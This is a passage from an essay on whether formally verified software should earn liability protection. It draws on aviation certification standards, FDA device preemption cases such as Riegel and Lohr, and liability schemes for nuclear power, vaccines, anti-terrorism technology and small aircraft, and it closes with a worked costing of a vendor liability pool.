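| Coverage | they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption | evidence that the syringe sensor's readings stay within the range the proof assumes |
| Completeness | the requirements cover every input condition and every output | a rule for what the motor does at each rate the nurse can set, and when the sensor sends nothing |
| Data flow | outputs depend only on the inputs they should | the dose does not change with the screen's brightness |
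| Extra code | nothing in the program lacks a requirement | reviewers find and remove a leftover factory routine that runs the motor at full speed |

Completeness is the most useful of these objectives for the debate about legal protection. A vendor that had proved only the pump's dose limit might claim a safe harbour, but it would not get full credit under an approach like DO-333, because the limit does not specify when the motor should run. Lawmakers worried about trivial proofs could borrow this objective.

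A set of requirements can cover every case and still be wrong in one of them, so DO-178C's objectives would not catch a limit typed as 100 instead of 10. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods cannot ensure that engineers have captured the system's safety needs correctly, and DO-178C does not cover that question either. The standard focuses on whether software meets its requirements, so the 737 MAX's flight-control function could pass such checks and still be dangerous.

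### What aircraft makers gained from proofs

Published evidence is encouraging but limited. Moy and Ledinot, whose article also had contributors from Airbus and a company that sells verification tools, report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the code changes. Bernardi and colleagues note that Airbus has published no financial figures, but they cite industry surveys with typical savings of 30% to 50%.

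Dassault-Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, tried formal proof on flight-control software in units of about 50,000 lines. It wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate several hundred conditions the software relied on. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month. Engineers had previously spent a month checking the same conditions by hand for every release, so the proofs saved no time on the first release and about a month on each later one.

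Few other companies have followed. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), which describes a tool built partly to produce evidence for certification, still finds few successful examples of formal methods in safety-critical practice. So proof has not become routine, even after fifteen years of counting officially towards certification. A safe harbour might also attract few vendors if it required as much supporting evidence as DO-333 does.

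Under *Sikkelee*, an injured passenger could sue even a company that earned full credit, and the certification file would be evidence for the jury.

### Why Riegel lost and Lohr won

Federal approval can stop a lawsuit over a medical device. In the 1970s a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of women sued. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put devices under the supervision of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law also forbids states to impose safety or effectiveness requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

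A risky new device needs full pre-market approval. The maker submits its design, labelling and manufacturing specifications, and the FDA decides whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks. A much easier route, called 510(k) clearance after a section of the Act, is open to a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Some of those older devices were on sale before 1976, and the FDA had never examined their safety.

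The FDA cleared Lora Lohr's pacemaker for sale after comparing it with an older model, without deciding that either was safe. The pacemaker failed, and Lohr needed emergency surgery and sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the company argued that clearance had imposed federal requirements that displaced state law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and let her claims proceed.

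Charles Riegel's catheter, made by Medtronic, had full approval. In 1996 his doctor inflated it in a blocked artery to 10 atmospheres, although the label gave a maximum of eight and warned against using it in arteries like his. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic for negligence and on other grounds. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the 1976 law blocked their claims. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, distinguishes clearance, which concerns equivalence, from approval, which concerns safety. After approval, a manufacturer must also make the device almost exactly as its application described.

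Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury would do the FDA's job badly. Jurors see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so they might punish a manufacturer for a design that saves more lives than a safer one would. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, found it hard to believe that Congress had taken away injured patients' right to sue without mentioning it, in a law meant to protect them. The majority replied that the text of the statute did take away that right.

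The decision covers few devices. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave full approval to 32. An approval took about 1,200 hours of review, and a clearance about 20. If the agency had reviewed all 3,148 as thoroughly, it would have needed

3,148 × 1,200 ≈ 3.8 million hours,

or nearly 1,900 people working full time, compared with about 31 for the clearances. Most infusion pumps reach the American market through clearance, so the patient in the running example could usually sue under state law.

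*Riegel* also left room for claims that a manufacturer had violated the federal requirements. Suppose the FDA fully approved a pump whose specification included the limit of 10 units an hour, and a patient alleged that the software exceeded it. The lawsuit would depend on whether the program met the approved specification, which is what a proof of correctness addresses. The manufacturer would not have to defend the choice of 10, because the FDA had already accepted it. A proof therefore protects a manufacturer most when a regulator has approved the specification, because otherwise the patient's lawyers can challenge the specification instead.

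The drawback is that an approved design is hard to change. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, which could delay urgent security updates to software. If the software is formally verified, the manufacturer would have to prove the new version correct and also wait for the agency.

### What the regulator had decided

In these cases, manufacturers generally had more protection from liability the more closely a regulator had examined the point in dispute. They were protected in the cases over Riegel's catheter, whose risks the FDA had weighed, and over airbags, where the Department of Transportation had considered and rejected a rule requiring them in every car. They were not protected in the cases over Lohr's pacemaker, whose safety nobody had judged, and over lap belts, which the department had never decided were as good as lap-and-shoulder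 belts.

Aircraft fit this pattern less well. The FAA examines engine designs in detail, yet Lycoming still had to face a jury. This is partly because Congress expressly displaced state requirements for medical devices but not for aircraft designs. Lycoming could also have asked the FAA for permission to change its carburettor. Broad protection from liability seems to require both close examination and a statute that grants the protection.

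Proof checking by itself resembles clearance more than approval. Reviewers who clear a device compare it with an older device, and a checker compares a program with a specification. Neither comparison shows that the older device or the specification is safe. If legislators followed the logic of *Lohr* and *Riegel*, they would give broad protection only to makers whose specification a regulator had examined, and only for the questions the regulator had considered. Proofs could reduce the work of such examinations, because the regulator's staff could leave the code to the checker and concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. They would still need clinical evidence that 10 units was the right limit.

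| Product | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Does compliance block state-law claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Department of Transportation | the manufacturer, with some government testing after sale | rarely, mainly when the regulator deliberately kept a choice open |
| Aircraft | FAA, which accepts DO-178C for software | FAA, partly through engineers at the manufacturer | usually not, though courts differ |
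| Devices with full approval | FDA, device by device | FDA, in about 1,200 hours | yes, except for claims that the maker broke federal requirements |
| Devices cleared as similar | an older device is the benchmark | FDA, in about 20 hours | mostly not |

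## Industries where the law capped or replaced liability

Charles Riegel lost his lawsuit because the FDA had approved his catheter, and he received no alternative compensation. Congress has limited manufacturers' liability in other industries, usually when companies were refusing to sell something the country wanted. Some of those laws provide another way to compensate victims. The laws most relevant to software cover nuclear power, vaccines, anti-terrorism technology and small aircraft.

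### Nuclear power

In the 1950s no insurer would cover the worst accident a nuclear power plant might have, and companies were reluctant to build plants without that insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner could owe the public. The owner had to buy as much insurance as the market offered, and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool that all reactor owners must pay into after a large accident.

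The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current terms. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. An accident that cost the public $3 billion would therefore cost the insurers $500 million and the owners

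($3 billion − $500 million) ÷ 95 ≈ $26 million per reactor,

even if their own plants had nothing to do with it. A 5% surcharge brings the maximum to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

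In return for the cap, owners must give up most of their usual defences after an accident that the regulator classes as extraordinary, so residents do not have to prove carelessness. The insurance also covers the plant's suppliers, which saves residents from working out which company made the mistake. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million.

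Critics regard the cap as an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters say it assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might not produce, or might produce more slowly (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Three Mile Island supports the supporters' view, but it is weak evidence of how the system would work in a disaster, because the accident cost less than half of one percent of the money now available. No accident has ever been expensive enough to draw on the pool.

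### Vaccines

According to the Supreme Court, parents' lawsuits against the makers of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986.

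Under the Act, an injured person files a petition against the government, not the maker, in a special court. A table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after the dose they should appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Other petitioners have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury, but nobody has to prove that the vaccine was defective or the maker careless. The money comes from a fund supported by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. PolicyRisk reports a fund balance of about $4.6 billion and a $250,000 cap on payments for pain and suffering.

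According to the Health Resources and Services Administration's *Data & Statistics* (2026), the court had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360 by August 2026, typically two to three years after filing. Petitioners had received about $5 billion and lawyers about $650 million, or 13 cents for each dollar of compensation. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimated that ordinary product lawsuits use up more than a dollar for each dollar a victim receives. The gap is large, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the fund's figure leaves out the cost of the court and the government's own lawyers.

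The fund also cost little per dose, about 66 cents between 2006 and 2024. In that time it paid out about $3.7 billion, including legal fees, while makers distributed 5.65 billion doses of the vaccines it covers. Some of this money probably went to people whom no vaccine had hurt, since about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

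A petitioner unhappy with the result can still sue the maker, but *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) left few grounds for a suit. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures after a DTP dose in 1992, at six months old. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their petition, and they lost. They then sued, arguing that the maker should have sold a safer design.

The Act protects vaccine makers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Justice Scalia, writing for a 6–2 majority, read this as treating the vaccine's design as a given, so a company could be liable only for mistakes in manufacturing or warnings. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would now ensure that companies kept their designs up to date.

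After *Bruesewitz*, a vaccine maker is largely safe from lawsuits if each dose matches the approved design and carries the right warnings. A proof of correctness would similarly show that a program matches its specification. However, people harmed by a badly specified program have no equivalent of the federal fund from which families harmed by a vaccine's design can claim compensation.

### Anti-terrorism technology

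The closest existing model for certified software is the SAFETY Act of 2002. Congress passed it because it feared that companies would not sell bomb detectors and similar products if one failure during an attack could bankrupt them. A seller earns liability protection by persuading the Department of Homeland Security that its product works. The protection covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism.

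The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) describes two levels of liability protection. The first, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires for each product. The department cannot require more insurance than the market reasonably offers, or insurance so expensive that it distorts the product's price. Victims can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers, and only in federal court. They cannot recover punitive damages, and the court subtracts from their award whatever they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

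At the second level, certification, the department reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended, is safe for that use, and "conforms to the Seller's specifications", according to the statute reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Litigation management*. If the department certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence protects the seller.

That defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable for its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers it knew about. The SAFETY Act protects sellers more broadly, because they can write their own specifications and sell to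 anybody. A victim can defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

Homeland Security Today reported that the department had passed 1,000 approvals about 15 years into the scheme, while *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) refers to thousands. The lower figure seems safer because it matches what the department has reported. Most recent approvals are for guards, sniffer dogs and stadium security, but the list also includes software. In November 2025 the department approved a program that uses deep learning to look for guns in security video (Department of Homeland Security, *Approved Technologies*). Few cybersecurity products have certification, although FireEye obtained it for some of its products in 2015 and officials later said they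 expected more (Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS*, 2024).

No court is known to have decided a case on the Act's protection, so nobody knows how well it would work at trial. The only prominent attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. In 2018 MGM Resorts, which owned the site, asked federal courts to declare that it owed the victims nothing because its security contractor held an approval under the Act (Los Angeles Times, *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors*, 2018). A lawyer interviewed for the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* called this the Act's first test and thought MGM was wrong. It was also unclear whether the shooting counted as terrorism, because the FBI had found no clear motive (Fortune, 2018). MGM agreed in 2019 to pay the victims up to $800 million, before any judge had answered these questions.

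The contractor defence has also become less certain. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (April 2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a soldier hurt by a suicide bomber could sue a military contractor under state law (Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*). The Department of Homeland Security has long maintained that the SAFETY Act preserves the defence as it stood in 2002, so later rulings should not weaken it, but a court might disagree.

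### Small aircraft

American companies delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many over decades-old aircraft, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally bars lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft over accidents more than 18 years after its first delivery.

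The Act has no compensation fund or insurance requirement, so a passenger hurt in an old aircraft can seek compensation only from parties other than the manufacturer, such as the pilot or the mechanic. The Act has four main exceptions. The manufacturer remains liable if it knowingly misled the FAA about a danger, if it gave a written warranty, or if the injured person was not on board or was a patient on a medical emergency flight.

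Each new part starts its own 18-year period. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a federal appeals court treated a helicopter's flight manual as a part and held that revising it could restart the period. The claimants alleged that the manual failed to warn pilots that the last two gallons of fuel were unusable. By the same logic, a software update would restart the period for whatever it changed, so the maker of a program updated every week would rarely benefit from the 18-year limit.

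Cessna resumed production in 1996, and by 2000 American companies were delivering about 2,800 small aircraft a year. The economy was booming, so the law was not the only cause of the increase. Deliveries stayed far below their 1978 level.

### What liability did to safety

The 1994 law let researchers compare similar aircraft with and without manufacturer liability. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that an aircraft's accident risk fell when it turned 18 and its manufacturer became immune. The paper used older aircraft from before the law to separate this change from the effects of age. It attributes the fall to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay, and its evidence on their behavior supports this.

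The study is good evidence that customers' precautions matter when customers control much of the risk. It is much weaker evidence that liability does not improve design, because a manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago and was still liable for every new one. The finding may apply to a clinic that skips its backups because its software vendor has guaranteed them, but it does not apply to a patient on an infusion pump, who cannot make the pump safer.

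### What liability did to research

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) linked insurance data on product liability costs to research spending at American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs spent more on research at low and moderate cost levels, but less at very high levels. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if companies were designing safer goods.

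Software makers pay so little for defects that they are probably on the rising part of this curve, so more liability might lead to more research, perhaps including on verification. But this extrapolates from factories 40 years ago. The study compared companies that differed in many other ways, and it measured spending, not accidents.

Around 1990, thousands of patients sued over failed jaw implants. The manufacturer went bankrupt, and the patients turned to DuPont, which had supplied a tiny amount of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. It and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents on implants then fell by about 36% compared with patents on other medical devices.

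A company that sells a component for a few cents, or gives it away, will not share liability for everything others build with it. Many people who write software libraries are in this position. The study measured patents, so it does not show whether patients lost useful devices or only risky ones.

In 1998, Congress responded to the shortage of implant materials with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from most lawsuits unless their material failed to meet the agreed specifications. This is the clearest American precedent for protecting a maker because its product met a specification. It works because a different company, the implant maker, chose the specification and remains liable for the implant. Congress could protect a software supplier that had proved its code correct, much as EU law already protects a supplier whose component was unsafe only because of the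 manufacturer's instructions.

Two other studies show that the effect depends on whose liability the law limits. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 Act. Clinical trials of vaccines for the affected diseases rose about two and a half times, though the other two policies raised demand without changing liability. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, presumably because doctors facing fewer lawsuits wanted fewer devices to prevent mistakes. If hospitals owed less for overdoses, they might likewise be willing to pay less for a verified pump.

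### Paying the victims when the certificate is wrong

The four laws differ most in what happens when the regulator's judgement turns out to be mistaken.

| | Who pays the victim | Who checks the product | If the check was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | insurers, then all reactor owners, up to about $16.3 billion | the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, throughout the plant's life | victims are paid, up to the cap |
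| Vaccines | a fund that a tax on doses pays for | the FDA, before sale and during production | the fund pays, but the maker is not liable for the design |
| Anti-terrorism technology, certified | the seller is presumed to owe nothing | the Department of Homeland Security, before approval and at renewal | the seller stays protected unless it deceived the department |
| Aircraft over 18 years old | the manufacturer owes nothing | the FAA, before sale | the manufacturer stays protected unless it knowingly misled the FAA |

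Suppose a government agency had certified the infusion pump, and nobody noticed that the dose limit in its specification was 100 instead of 10. The 20 injured patients have lost $40 million. Under a rule like the SAFETY Act's, they would probably recover nothing from the maker, because the software matched its specification and the maker had not deceived anyone. A rule like the vaccine Act's would also protect the maker, but the patients could claim from a fund.

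The fund might not cost much. If such a mistake would cause $40 million in losses and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening over the life of the product, the expected loss is $400,000, which a levy of $2 on each of 200,000 pumps would cover. Pumps with faulty sensors would stay under ordinary liability law. A levy on one product could not raise $40 million in time, so the fund would have to cover many products whose mistakes are unrelated. It would also need a list of covered harms, similar to the vaccine table. This is easy for a pump, because the log records what dose the software ordered and a doctor can say whether it was dangerous. It would be much harder to list the ways a spreadsheet or an email program can hurt a business.

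An agency that certifies software also has to be willing to approve it. In the first 16 months of the SAFETY Act scheme, the Department of Homeland Security approved six technologies. A lawyer quoted in Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005) suggested that staff might be protecting themselves from criticism in case something they approved failed. After the department improved its process, it approved 68 more in about 14 months. Proofs would not remove that worry, because staff would still have to judge whether the specification is safe, and critics are most likely to blame them for that decision.

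The nuclear industry also inspects itself. Each plant owner must help pay for a disaster at another owner's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Software vendors that pooled their liability would have the same reason to inspect one another's specifications and assumptions, and they would know more about the subject than most regulators.

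### Weekly updates and shared defects

Nuclear companies, vaccine makers and aircraft manufacturers asked Congress for protection because they faced lawsuits they could not afford. Most software vendors do not face such lawsuits, so they would have little reason to accept inspections or pay into a pool unless Congress first made them liable.

Regulators also assume that a product stays much the same after they examine it. A SAFETY Act approval lasts five to eight years, and a vendor that updates its program every week would release at least 260 versions in that time. The department's rules allow for some change by requiring a seller to report a modification only if it takes the product outside the scope of its approval, and the protection continues if the department does not object. But someone has to decide whether each update falls within that scope, and a security fix that looks harmless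 can introduce a new fault.

Proofs would help here if the approval described a property instead of a particular product. An agency could approve the pump's specification and its list of assumptions, then protect every version for which a public checker accepts a proof. It would need to review the pump again only when the maker changed the specification or the assumptions. In the xv6 kernel verification, an AI agent could repair the proofs within hours of a change, so weekly updates may now be possible for small programs.

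Shared defects are harder to deal with. A radiation leak affects one area. Vaccine claims arrive steadily, which makes their cost fairly predictable: by the Health Resources and Services Administration's figures, the fund paid out between $170 million and $290 million in every financial year from 2011 to 2025. A single bug can reach all of a vendor's customers on the same morning. Suppose 100 vendors form a pool on the nuclear model. Each carries $20 million of insurance and agrees to pay up to $3 million after a disaster anywhere in the pool. If one vendor's defect costs its customers $500 million, the pool raises

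$20 million + 100 × $3 million = $320 million,

or 64% of the loss, which is far more than most vendors could pay alone. But if the defect is in a library that ten of the vendors use, and each has $500 million of losses, the pool raises at most

10 × $20 million + 100 × $3 million = $500 million

against losses of $5 billion, and each customer gets a tenth of what it lost. A vendor pool would therefore have to keep track of which libraries its members share, and it would have good reason to pay for proofs of those libraries first.
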